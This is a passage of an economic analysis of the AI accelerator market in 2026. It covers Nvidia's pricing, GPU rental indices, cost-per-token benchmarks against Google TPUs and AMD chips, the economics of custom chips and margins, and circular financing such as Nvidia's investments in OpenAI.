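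If a buyer has to pay $70 instead of $50 to get the rival's system in time, the ceiling on Nvidia's price in the example rises from $95 to $125. The buyer's threat to leave also matters less to Nvidia, which can sell the rack to the next customer in line. A shortage that affects all suppliers therefore protects Nvidia's price even from rivals with good chips.

Rents react to a shortage faster than purchase prices, which buyers often agree long before delivery. Before 2026, rents were falling. An index of rents for the H100, Nvidia's main Hopper chip, fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025 as more providers entered the market, according to Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025). In 2026, the newest chips became much more expensive to rent. Tunguz (2026) reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April on an index by the marketplace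 Ornn. By November 28 it had reached $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B300, a later Blackwell chip with more memory, then rented for $10.85 an hour, after falling 5.7% in a week.

The April and November figures for the B200 may come from different indices, so its rent may not have quadrupled. Advertised rents can also be well above what customers pay. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised rent of $3.53 an hour for the H100, compared with $2.74 in transactions.

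Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a smaller rise in posted on-demand prices. The median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though a gaming card in this group may have held the median down. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for chips released before 2020 fell. On Nvidia's November earnings call, however, Kress told analysts that customers were renewing multiyear contracts for older Hopper chips at twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically written summary. That is hard to reconcile with an H100 rent of $2.74, and she may have been describing the best contracts.

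Nvidia's reported price increases for early 2027, often above 15%, are much smaller than the rise in rents for its newest chips. Cloud companies that rent out chips have so far kept most of the gain from the shortage, which suggests Nvidia could have charged more in 2026 without losing sales. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because long contracts at older rents cover much of the capacity. Rents could also fall again once supply catches up, as they did in 2025, and the price of rival chips would then matter more.

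### Who is cheapest per token

Nvidia argues that its systems do so much more work than cheaper rivals that they cost less per token. On one of its websites, it credits its Blackwell systems with the "lowest documented cost per million tokens". In August 2026, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* announced that Vera Rubin did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as a GB300 rack, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia made these measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had yet to review them, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. In July, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) had reported a smaller gain for engineering samples, about five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack. That test used a different model and an older rack for comparison. Both results can help a customer decide whether to upgrade, but they are little help in estimating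 the price ceiling because they compare only Nvidia systems.

The best independent measurements come from InferenceX, a public benchmark. SemiAnalysis runs openly available AI models on different systems and divides the output by each system's estimated total cost of ownership. Nvidia and AMD engineers help tune the software for their own chips.

A chip's measured output depends on how fast it answers each user. A chip that serves many users at once produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer. In one test in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The same chip can therefore be cheap per token for overnight work and very expensive for a voice assistant.

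Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, tested Nvidia and AMD chips in August on recordings of 393 real coding sessions, in which AI agents read very long texts and call on other programs. Nvidia was far ahead on several models. On GLM 5.3, at 150 tokens per second per user, its chips were up to five times cheaper per token with widely used open-source software. SemiAnalysis calculated in *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* that Nvidia would still be cheaper if AMD gave its chips away, provided that power, buildings and other costs make up more than a fifth of the total cost of the AMD system. In such a case, the ceiling that AMD's chips set on Nvidia's price is above what Nvidia already charges, so even free AMD chips would not force a price cut.

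But with AMD's own software, the MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 rack on performance per dollar on the same model, over part of the range that SemiAnalysis tested. Quilici and colleagues say most AI labs don't want to use that software in production because it lacks many features. On another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X matched the B200 on one measure until August 21. Improvements to the open-source software then put Nvidia ahead, though neither company had changed its chips.

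In September, SemiAnalysis published the first outside tests of Google's TPUv7 and found up to 50% better performance per dollar than on Nvidia's B200 and B300. At 100 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* lists a cost of $0.181 per million tokens on the TPU, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. Google's previous generation cost nearly five times as much per token as Nvidia's H100, according to figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in AIgazine's *NVIDIA widens 5x cost advantage as new benchmarks show lead*, though those figures used rental prices.

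At that speed, Nvidia's claim to the lowest cost per token is wrong for the B200 and B300. If switching cost nothing, the B200's total cost would have to fall by about 18% to match the TPU's. If the purchase price again makes up 79% of the total, Nvidia would have to cut that price by 23%. The gap would be smaller for a buyer if the TPU figure is what Google itself pays, because Google adds a profit when it sells to others.

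The TPU test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, which SemiAnalysis considers less realistic than its coding sessions. It also compared the TPU with Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, not its racks. If Vera Rubin really delivers five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack, the TPUv7's 50% lead over Blackwell servers would not be enough to compete with it. The TPU would then mainly put pressure on the price of Nvidia's older chips.

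## Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips as competitors

Google's TPUv7 beat Nvidia's Blackwell servers on cost in SemiAnalysis's September test. In April 2026, Google released an eighth generation in two versions, the 8t for training models and the 8i for inference (running a finished model to answer users). Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also have their own accelerators, OpenAI is about to deploy one, and AMD has started shipping complete racks.

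How much each chip pushes down Nvidia's prices depends partly on who can get it. Microsoft makes its Maia chip only for its own data centers, as Meta does with its MTIA chip. Google uses its TPU and Amazon uses its Trainium for their own work, but both also rent them to customers, and Google now sells some TPUs outright. AMD sells its Instinct accelerators to anyone, including Microsoft and Meta.

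A chip that only Microsoft can use helps only Microsoft bargain with Nvidia, which could give Microsoft a discount and charge everyone else the old price. When Google rents TPUs to any AI lab or trading firm, they all have an alternative to Nvidia, so a discount for one customer would no longer be enough.

Nvidia could still lose a lot of sales to in-house chips because a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

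### Google

Until 2026, customers could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of that year, according to Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Revenue from these deliveries was small at that point. By the third quarter, TPU systems, which combine the chips with networking and software, were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*.

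Google gave no figure for its sales of TPU systems, which probably brought in a few billion dollars at most. Google Cloud's revenue for July to September rose by about $15.5 billion from a year earlier, to $30.7 billion, and its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said growth was very strong even without TPU systems. *雲端營收翻倍 Google仍燒91億現金* (黃, 2026) reported that Google expects more revenue from these systems in the fourth quarter and a clear rise in 2027.

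Kurian said Google has about 100 significant TPU customers. He named Anthropic, Apple, the trading firms Citadel Securities and Jump Trading, and the California Institute of Technology among them. In November, Google added a version of its eighth-generation TPU for customers who need to protect sensitive data while the chip is processing it (EconoTimes, *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads*, 2026). Google needs this feature less for its own models, which suggests that it now takes outside buyers seriously.

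Anthropic, which is partly owned by Google, is the largest outside customer for Google's TPU chips whose contracts are public. According to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus for a stock market listing includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases on TPU systems through Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips. That averages about $8 billion a quarter, or 7% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

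Parekh puts Anthropic's total spending on TPUs at roughly $400 billion, but only $161.2 billion of that is certain to be for TPUs. The rest consists of a $114.5 billion contract with Google Cloud and the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic estimates it could spend from 2028 to 2031. Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the cloud contract is for TPUs, and its estimate for later years is not a commitment.

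OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, The Information reported in October. OpenAI had advertised for an engineer to lead the tuning of its best models for training and inference on TPUs. Buying the chips would be a bigger step than the rentals of 2025, but Huang wrote in August that OpenAI had also committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030.

Other companies will sell access to TPUs too. Oracle is buying the eighth-generation chips and will offer them in its cloud from 2027, the first large cloud provider other than Google to do so. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake, has a $16.8 billion contract with Google. Like Nvidia, Google is using its credit to support other companies. In Alphabet's quarterly report, Rijo found $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies'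 data centers and power equipment.

Google's own needs limit how far TPUs can undercut Nvidia. In July, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, said that the first priority was to allocate enough chips to Google's own model development. Outside customers get the remaining chips, so a lab that wants a hundred thousand TPUs next quarter may be unable to buy them at any price. Google also still uses Nvidia's GPUs alongside TPUs to run its models.

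### Amazon

Amazon launched Trainium3 in December 2025 and rents out its chips through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales for July to September 2026 rose 39.3% from a year earlier, to an annual rate of $184 billion. It did not report how much of that came from Trainium.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is roughly 570,000 chips a quarter. He was probably counting Nvidia's GPUs as well as Amazon's Trainium chips, so the figure is an upper limit on how many of its own chips Amazon installs.

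Amazon's other figures combine Trainium with Graviton, its line of CPUs. On the October call, Jassy said that the two had saved customers over $2 billion in the quarter and that their revenue commitments had grown more than 20-fold in a year, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). If customers saved 30% by choosing Amazon's chips, which is a guess, they would have spent about $4.7 billion on them, around a tenth of AWS revenue. Graviton may account for much of that total.

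Twenty-fold growth is hard to interpret without the starting figure, and a few contracts with AI labs could account for it. Anthropic uses Trainium, and OpenAI also uses Amazon's chips. Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside AWS in late 2027. Until then, customers that want the chip have to move their work to Amazon's cloud, which raises the cost of switching for those with data and staff elsewhere.

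In September 2026, Kurian claimed that Google's business selling TPUs was twice the size of its nearest hyperscaler rival's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). He presumably meant Amazon. Neither company publishes a figure that would let outsiders check his claim.

### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026 and claimed 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was using at the time. In March, Meta set out plans for four generations of MTIA, starting with the MTIA 300. Earlier MTIA chips mostly ranked posts and advertisements, which is more predictable work than training a frontier model. Neither company publishes volumes or rents its chip to outsiders, so there is no market price to compare with Nvidia's.

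Microsoft and Meta have their own accelerators, Maia and MTIA, but still buy from other companies. Both were among the first customers for AMD's new racks, and Parekh lists Meta as a TPU customer. They may want every chip they can get during the shortage, or their own chips may suit only part of their work.

OpenAI is designing an accelerator with Broadcom. In October 2025 the two companies announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of these chips by the end of 2029, and Parekh, citing Reuters, expected the first to be in use by the end of 2026. AMD has announced that OpenAI will use AMD CPUs to run the first systems built around the new chip. OpenAI could soon be running its models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as well as its own, which would put it in a better position than most buyers to compare prices.

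### AMD

AMD sells its newest accelerator, the Instinct MI455X, in racks called Helios. Volume shipments began in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were running their first racks by early November, according to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*.

AMD's data center revenue for July to September, which includes its EPYC server CPUs, was $8.5 billion, up 97% from a year earlier. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reported that AMD forecast on its earnings call that AI chip sales would overtake server CPU sales in the fourth quarter. Accelerators therefore brought in less than half of the third-quarter total, or under about $4.3 billion. Nvidia's data center revenue, which also includes networking and CPUs, was at least 25 times AMD's accelerator sales.

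The gap should narrow. AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion. If its other businesses again bring in $4.8 billion, about $12.2 billion will come from data centers and over half of that from accelerators. AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with server CPU sales doubling and AI sales growing even faster.

AMD's plans for 2027 also give a rough idea of its prices. Its customers plan to install about 3 gigawatts of its systems that year. AMD's revenue should be a little over $50 billion in 2026, so 80% growth would bring it to more than $90 billion in 2027. If data center sales make up 80% of that, they will come to roughly $75 billion, or $25 billion per gigawatt. Much of that will come from server CPUs, so accelerator revenue must be well below $25 billion per gigawatt. Kress's estimate for Nvidia's Vera Rubin was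 about $40 billion per gigawatt. Part of the difference is that Nvidia sells more of the equipment in the building, but the rest should reflect AMD charging lower prices, its systems doing less computing per megawatt, or both.

AMD attracts customers with financial deals as well as its prices. It has given some of them warrants, which are rights to buy its shares cheaply. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that AMD also invested $1 billion in Meta's latest share sale and committed $5 billion to Anthropic.

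### What a custom chip still costs

A company that designs its own accelerator avoids Nvidia's margin but still pays the margins of other firms. A design partner such as Broadcom turns the company's plans into a chip that a factory can make, and often buys the finished chips from the factory and resells them. Broadcom has perhaps 70% of this business and Marvell most of the rest. TSMC, which makes the chips, reported a gross margin of over 60% at the end of 2025. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply the memory, at prices raised by a shortage. Nvidia pays TSMC and the memory makers too, so the saving has to come from replacing Nvidia's margin with the design partner's smaller one.

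In the invented $100 Nvidia system used earlier, the GPUs cost $14 to make and the rest of the rack $11. Suppose a hyperscaler builds the same system with its own chips. Its design partner pays $14 to make the chips and sells them to the hyperscaler for $35, a gross margin of 60%. The hyperscaler buys the other parts itself for $11 and spends $6 per system on its own engineers and software. The total is $52, a little over half of Nvidia's price.

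The saving shrinks if the custom system does less work. If it does 70% of the work of Nvidia's system, matching Nvidia's output costs $74, before any extra power and buildings. At half the work, it costs $104, and the hyperscaler would have done better to buy from Nvidia. The saving also shrinks if the hyperscaler builds fewer systems. With half as many, engineering costs $12 per system instead of $6, and the $74 rises to $83. This is one reason why only very large buyers design accelerators, and why Google might want outside customers for TPUs even at a modest profit.

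A rise in memory prices can cost the owner of a custom chip more than it costs Nvidia. If the price of the $7 of memory in the system rises by half, Nvidia's cost rises by $3.50, but a design partner that insists on its 60% margin would raise its price by $8.75. A hyperscaler can avoid this markup by buying the memory itself or by getting the partner to pass it on at cost.

A hyperscaler can also bring in a second partner. Analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported in November that Google had chosen the Taiwanese company MediaTek as its sole design supplier for TPUs from around the ninth generation. According to 黃, Broadcom led the work on the 8i, which has a higher margin. In the example, a partner that accepted 40% instead of 60% would save the hyperscaler about $12 per system.

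An outside TPU customer also pays Google's profit. If Google added a 30% gross margin to the $52 system, the customer would pay $74. If the TPU did 70% of the work of Nvidia's system, the customer would pay about $106 for the same output. The TPU could then save Google money without saving the customer any. The TPUs that SemiAnalysis tested performed better than that, but their cost advantage will still be smaller for a bank or a lab than for Google.

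These price differences distort market shares. Epoch AI values Nvidia's and AMD's chips at what customers pay, but values the TPUs that Google keeps at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. If half the world's AI work ran on Nvidia's systems at $100 and half on custom systems that cost their owners $74 for the same output, Nvidia would still collect 57% of the spending, so its share of spending can stay high even as its share of the work falls.

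Epoch AI estimates that Google had more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its TPUs. The chip companies seldom publish unit sales, and Epoch AI warns that its figures are often very uncertain. The figures also end before the first TPU deliveries to customers' data centers and AMD's first Helios racks.

### Gross margins at AMD and Broadcom

AMD's and Broadcom's margins show what companies earn on AI chips without Nvidia's position in software and systems. The table gives adjusted gross margins for Nvidia and AMD, which leave out some costs of past acquisitions. AMD's figure also leaves out share-based pay, which Nvidia has counted as a cost in its adjusted figures since the start of fiscal 2027.

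| Company | Period | Gross margin | Gross profit per dollar of direct cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Quarter to October 25, 2026 | 74.9% | $2.98 |
| Broadcom, chips only | Late 2025 | about 67% | about $2 |
| AMD | July to September 2026 | 56% | $1.27 |

AMD's 56% adjusted margin covers PC processors, game consoles and server CPUs as well as accelerators, and its margin on accelerators is probably lower. AMD expects its overall margin to fall to about 55% in the fourth quarter, just as accelerators become its largest data center business, though more expensive memory could also cause the fall. AMD (2026) reported an unadjusted margin of 54% for April to June, compared with 56% adjusted.

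The 67% margin is for Broadcom's chip business alone, which includes networking chips and parts for phones. Broadcom's company-wide margin is not a good guide because it includes software, which the company sells at a margin of more than 90%. In December 2025, chief financial officer Kirsten Spears warned that a larger share of sales from AI would reduce Broadcom's overall margin. AI chips have become a bigger part of the business since then, so 67% may be too high for late 2026.

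If Nvidia earned AMD's 56% margin on a system that costs $25 to make, it would charge about $57 instead of $100. At Broadcom's 67%, it would charge about $76. These prices are a rough guide to how much Nvidia could lose if it became an ordinary seller of AI chips. Even then, it would probably keep some of its advantage, because it orders far more wafers and memory than AMD and may pay less for them, which could explain part of the gap between the two companies' margins.

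The gap between AMD and Nvidia is even wider after research and overheads. AMD kept 21% of its third-quarter revenue as operating income, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*. Nvidia kept 67%, because its $9.2 billion of operating expenses were only 8% of its much larger revenue. Nvidia could therefore cut its prices a lot and still make money on each system, while AMD has much less room to respond.

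AMD and Nvidia both expect lower margins in the same quarter, which fits Kress's explanation that memory costs are causing Nvidia's fall. AMD expects a fall of one point, compared with Nvidia's three or so, but much of AMD's sales still come from server and PC processors, which don't use the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators. This evidence is weak, because accelerators' growing share of AMD's sales could lower its margin even if memory prices didn't rise.

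### The effect on Nvidia so far

Nvidia's margin stayed between 74.8% and 75.0% for the four quarters to October 2026, while Google, Amazon and AMD were all selling more chips. Its sales to hyperscalers, the buyers with the most alternatives, kept growing, but more slowly over the year than its other data center sales.

| Growth in Nvidia's data center sales | Hyperscalers | Other buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
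| Year to the July 2026 quarter | 101% | 138% |
| Year to the October 2026 quarter | about 71% | 195% |
| July to October 2026 quarter | 23% | 18% |

The first two rows look like evidence that hyperscalers are turning to their own chips, but the last row shows that sales to hyperscalers grew faster than the rest in the latest quarter. The yearly figures depend heavily on late 2025, when hyperscalers' purchases jumped by about 45% in one quarter and the other group's fell slightly. The other group also includes the neoclouds, some of which Nvidia has helped to finance, so the group's faster growth may be due more to that financing than to competition.

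Hyperscalers' own spending is a better measure. Amazon plans to raise its capital spending 72%, from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026, according to D'Innocenzio, which is about as fast as Nvidia's hyperscaler sales grew. Alphabet's capital spending more than doubled over the year to the third quarter, to $51.4 billion. If Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers had doubled, they would have been $70 billion in the October quarter instead of $60.1 billion. One would expect such a shortfall if Google, which has the most established accelerator, were giving Nvidia a smaller share of its budget. But capital spending also pays for land, buildings and power equipment, and Nvidia does not publish its sales to each hyperscaler.

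These figures may mean that rivals have so far only absorbed demand that Nvidia could not meet. Jassy told investors that customers were taking Amazon's new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it. AMD also reported more demand than it could supply, and Google is rationing TPUs. Nvidia expects supply to limit its growth in the coming fiscal year. If every accelerator finds a buyer, a lab that rents TPUs has not necessarily canceled an order for GPUs, and Nvidia can keep its price because another customer will pay it.

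The companies making these statements all want investors to believe their chips are in demand, but rents for Nvidia's newest chips rose steeply in 2026, which supports the statements. This interpretation explains 2026 well but does not predict what will happen when the shortage ends, and rivals plan to deliver most of their chips after 2026.

| Competing supply | Expected or actual start |
| --- | --- |
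| TPU systems in customers' own data centers | Second quarter of 2026 |
| AMD's Helios racks | Third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI's chip with Broadcom | By the end of 2026 |
| TPUs in Oracle's cloud | 2027 |
| About 3 gigawatts of AMD systems | During 2027 |
| Trainium outside AWS | Late 2027 |

The other reading is that competition is already affecting buyers' plans but not yet Nvidia's accounts. Buyers agree on prices long before delivery, so Nvidia's October 2026 margin reflects deals made when Helios did not exist and few customers could get TPUs. Kuo expects TPU orders from OpenAI and Anthropic to support shipments through 2029. Parekh cites an analyst's estimate that TPU sales will reach $138 billion in 2028, nearly a fifth of the $741 billion that Nvidia's forecast implies for its fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028.

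The strongest evidence for a delayed effect comes from inside Nvidia. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Dina (2026) in *‘I don’t even need you guys’*, Huang told his finance staff before he resigned that big cloud providers planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. If that is right, at least some of Nvidia's largest customers were already ordering less than it had expected.

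Huang's remark seems inconsistent with what Nvidia did next. Its supply commitments grew by another $111 billion between July and October, and Kress raised her growth forecast. In October, according to the same report, Huang told a group of neocloud executives that he did not need them because Elon Musk would take all their capacity. Perhaps he expected hyperscalers to buy less in later years and other customers to make up for it. He may also have been bluffing, since he was urging the neoclouds to charge their customers more.

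The evidence so far favors excess demand as the explanation for 2026. Given the dates of the rival projects, any delayed effect from them would probably appear in 2027 or 2028. Nvidia's share of hyperscalers' capital spending will not resolve the question during the shortage, because it could fall if buyers prefer other chips or if Nvidia cannot make enough of its own.

Amazon and Alphabet have both said that their capital spending will rise significantly in 2027. If Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers fall short of its forecasts in such a year, its inventory can help show whether the cause is limited supply or customers switching to other chips. If inventory stays low, supply is the likely cause. If inventory grows, or Nvidia takes charges on wafers and memory it has promised to buy, hyperscalers have probably switched some of their orders.

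The prices that different buyers pay for the same Nvidia rack would be even better evidence. If Microsoft and Google start paying less than neoclouds, and their larger orders don't fully explain the gap, Nvidia is lowering its prices for buyers who have alternatives. Nvidia doesn't publish these prices, so the evidence will probably come from leaks, but the rents that cloud companies charge are public. If the rental premium for Nvidia's B200 over AMD's MI355X fell from its July 2026 level of about 66%, neoclouds couldn't afford to pay Nvidia as much, even if Nvidia's reported margin hadn't yet changed.

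## What counts as circular financing

Nvidia supplies some customers with money or credit, so even a leaked price would not show everything a buyer gets from the company. The US Federal Reserve called part of this activity "circular financing" in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. Others use the phrase for almost any deal in which AI companies pay one another, including deals that bring the investor no sales.

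### The Federal Reserve's account

The report included the Fed's first section on borrowing for data centers. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that developers use leases signed by large technology companies to finance construction. A company with strong credit can thus support a weaker borrower "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the stronger company.

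Chip makers also help AI labs and computing companies borrow money to buy GPUs. According to 樊志菁 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, the Fed found that GPU makers often give residual value guarantees on GPUs used as collateral for loans. If the GPUs turn out to be worth less than an agreed amount, the chip maker covers the shortfall. Chip designers and hyperscalers often buy shares in the same borrowers, and the Fed described the combination as circular financing.

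The Fed was mainly concerned with who would lose money in a slump. A chip maker that owns shares in a customer and also guarantees its debts would lose on both at once. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* that the Fed also saw a possible benefit. Large companies might absorb losses that would otherwise spread through the financial system, though their exposure could be far greater than the liabilities on their balance sheets.

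This account is too narrow for judging Nvidia's sales because it concentrates on debt support combined with shares, so it would miss a large share purchase without any guarantee. It is also too broad because it covers hyperscalers that support the developers of buildings they will rent themselves. Those hyperscalers are the customers, and none of the money comes back to them as sales.

### A definition for judging sales

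Financing is circular if a seller supplies capital or credit beyond ordinary payment terms to a customer, or to a company that buys on the customer's behalf, and the customer then uses it to pay for the seller's products.

The phrase "on the customer's behalf" matters because the user of an AI chip is often not its owner. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) described a shift toward leases, joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to own particular assets. Nvidia can help bring about the same sale by supporting the lab that uses a rack, the neocloud that rents it out, the vehicle that owns it or the landlord of the building.

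The second condition is hard to check because money from different investors is interchangeable. Suppose a lab raises $10 billion from Nvidia and $20 billion from other investors, then spends $15 billion on Nvidia's systems and $15 billion on staff, electricity and other chips. Nobody can say whose money paid for the systems. At most $10 billion of Nvidia's money came back, since that is all it supplied.

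The effect on demand is a different quantity, the sales that Nvidia would not have made without the investment. If the lab would have bought $12 billion of Nvidia's systems anyway, the investment added $3 billion of sales. The effect can also be larger than the investment. If $2 billion from Nvidia leads banks to lend a neocloud another $8 billion, and the neocloud spends the full $10 billion on Nvidia racks that it could not otherwise have bought, the investment added $10 billion of sales.

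Outsiders can see the investment and sometimes the purchases, but they have to guess what the customer would have done without the money. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in the same month as the Fed's report, likewise warns in its foreword that circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge.

### Trade credit, strategic investments and round-tripping

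Almost every manufacturer lets its customers pay some time after delivery. This trade credit is a loan that the customer spends on the seller's goods, so the definition has to exclude it explicitly. It is excluded because the seller only delays the payment, and the customer normally pays within weeks with money it already has or can raise elsewhere.

Nvidia relied on this distinction in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It denied using vendor financing to increase its revenue and said customers took an average of 53 days to pay. That was a fair answer to the charge that Nvidia was giving customers multi-year loans to buy its chips, but it did not cover share purchases or promises to rent capacity. Nvidia has since given some large buyers a year to pay, which is long for trade credit, although those buyers could probably have borrowed the money from a bank.

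A strategic investment is not circular either if it isn't tied to a purchase from Nvidia. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of shares in Intel, which would build CPUs for Nvidia's systems. In March 2026, it announced investments of $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, which make lasers and other optical parts for data center networks, and promised to buy from both. Nvidia is the customer in these deals, which may help it secure scarce parts but do not fund purchases of its GPUs.

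Round-tripping is a sale with no purpose except to create revenue. For example, one company might pay another $100 million for consulting it does not need, while the second buys $100 million of racks from the first and never switches them on. Both report higher revenue, though neither has gained anything. Circular financing differs because the customer wants the product. Rents for Nvidia's newest chips kept rising in 2026, which is strong evidence that its customers want them.

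An arrangement can start as circular financing and move closer to round-tripping. For example, Nvidia might sell racks to a neocloud and promise to rent any capacity that other tenants don't. If no other tenants appear, Nvidia ends up paying to use nearly all the machines it sold. The sale would still be genuine if Nvidia had work for the machines, but if it left them idle, the economic result would be much the same as if it had kept them in its warehouse.

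### How the cash moves in each form

The table shows ways to finance a $1 billion sale of racks that cost Nvidia $250 million to supply. In the first row, Nvidia pays the customer $1 billion for shares. In the remaining rows, banks and other investors provide the money because Nvidia has reduced their risk.

| Form of support | Nvidia's cash right after the sale | What Nvidia may have to pay later |
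| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in the customer | Down $250 million | Nothing |
| Promise to buy unsold capacity | Up $750 million | Rent for whatever other tenants do not take |
| Renting back the chips it sold | Up $750 million | Rent for the whole term |
| Guarantee of a loan or lease | Up $750 million | The customer's unpaid debts or rent |
| Chip-backed loan with a guaranteed resale value | Up $750 million | The shortfall if the chips fetch less than promised |

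Nvidia's cash immediately after the sale differs by $1 billion between the first row and the rest, but the worst outcomes can be the same. Suppose Nvidia guarantees the full $1 billion loan, the customer defaults before repaying any of it, and the chips are worthless. Nvidia pays $1 billion, which turns its $750 million gain into a $250 million loss. It would lose the same amount on shares that became worthless. But if the customer does well, the shares can gain value without limit, while a guarantee earns Nvidia at most a fee.

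When Nvidia buys shares in a lab that rents its computing, the cash takes a longer route, through a cloud company. The cloud company, in which Nvidia has not invested, pays Nvidia for the racks first. Nvidia's investment reaches the cloud company later, as the lab pays its rent over several years. The investment helps at the start by making the lab's promise to pay rent more believable.

A neocloud borrows to buy GPUs, and its lenders worry that tenants may leave before it has repaid the loan. Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity sets a minimum income from the GPUs, so the neocloud can borrow more or pay less interest. If other tenants take all the capacity, Nvidia pays nothing, and its support never appears as spending.

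Renting back is more expensive for Nvidia because it owes the rent whether or not other tenants want the machines. In September 2025, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to pay Lambda $1.3 billion over four years to rent servers containing 10,000 of Nvidia's own GPUs. That comes to about $3.70 an hour for each GPU. The index of H100 rents was $2.36 in June 2025, though Lambda's servers may have held newer chips.

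Nvidia's researchers need a lot of computing, so the rented GPUs are useful. Renting from Lambda also saved Nvidia from having to find a building and power. But it probably cost more than owning the same machines, because Nvidia can get its own GPUs for what they cost to make, while Lambda had to recover the price it paid for them. A plausible reason for paying the difference is that Nvidia wanted to support a customer that was trying to grow.

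Nvidia plays no part in some chip-backed loans. A bank lends to a neocloud, takes the GPUs as security and sells them if the neocloud defaults. The neocloud spends the money on Nvidia's products, but the bank judges the risk itself. The loan becomes circular if Nvidia lends the money, guarantees the loan or the chips' resale value, or supplies the share capital that the bank requires the neocloud to have.

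### OpenAI

On September 22, 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. The first gigawatt, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, was due in the second half of 2026.

Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI fits the definition very closely. OpenAI would get the money only as it installed Nvidia's systems, so the investment depended on purchases regardless of how OpenAI spent the money. At Kress's later figure of about $40 billion in potential Nvidia revenue per gigawatt, Nvidia would have invested roughly a quarter of what it received.

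A letter of intent does not oblige either side to go ahead, however, and that November Nvidia warned investors that it might never sign a final agreement. OpenAI announced a different deal on February 27, 2026. Nvidia would invest $30 billion as part of a $110 billion funding round, and OpenAI would use 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity, 3 for inference and 2 for training. The announcement did not repeat the step-by-step schedule. In March, Huang said that the full $100 billion was probably no longer possible because he expected OpenAI to go public.

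The $30 billion is still circular, but its link to purchases is looser. OpenAI announced the money and the capacity together, but without a schedule it could spend the money on salaries or another company's chips. Amazon committed $50 billion in the same round, some of it subject to conditions OpenAI had yet to meet, and OpenAI agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips. Two companies that sell computing to OpenAI committed $80 billion of the $110 billion. OpenAI may spend some of Nvidia's money on Trainium and some of Amazon's on Nvidia's GPUs.

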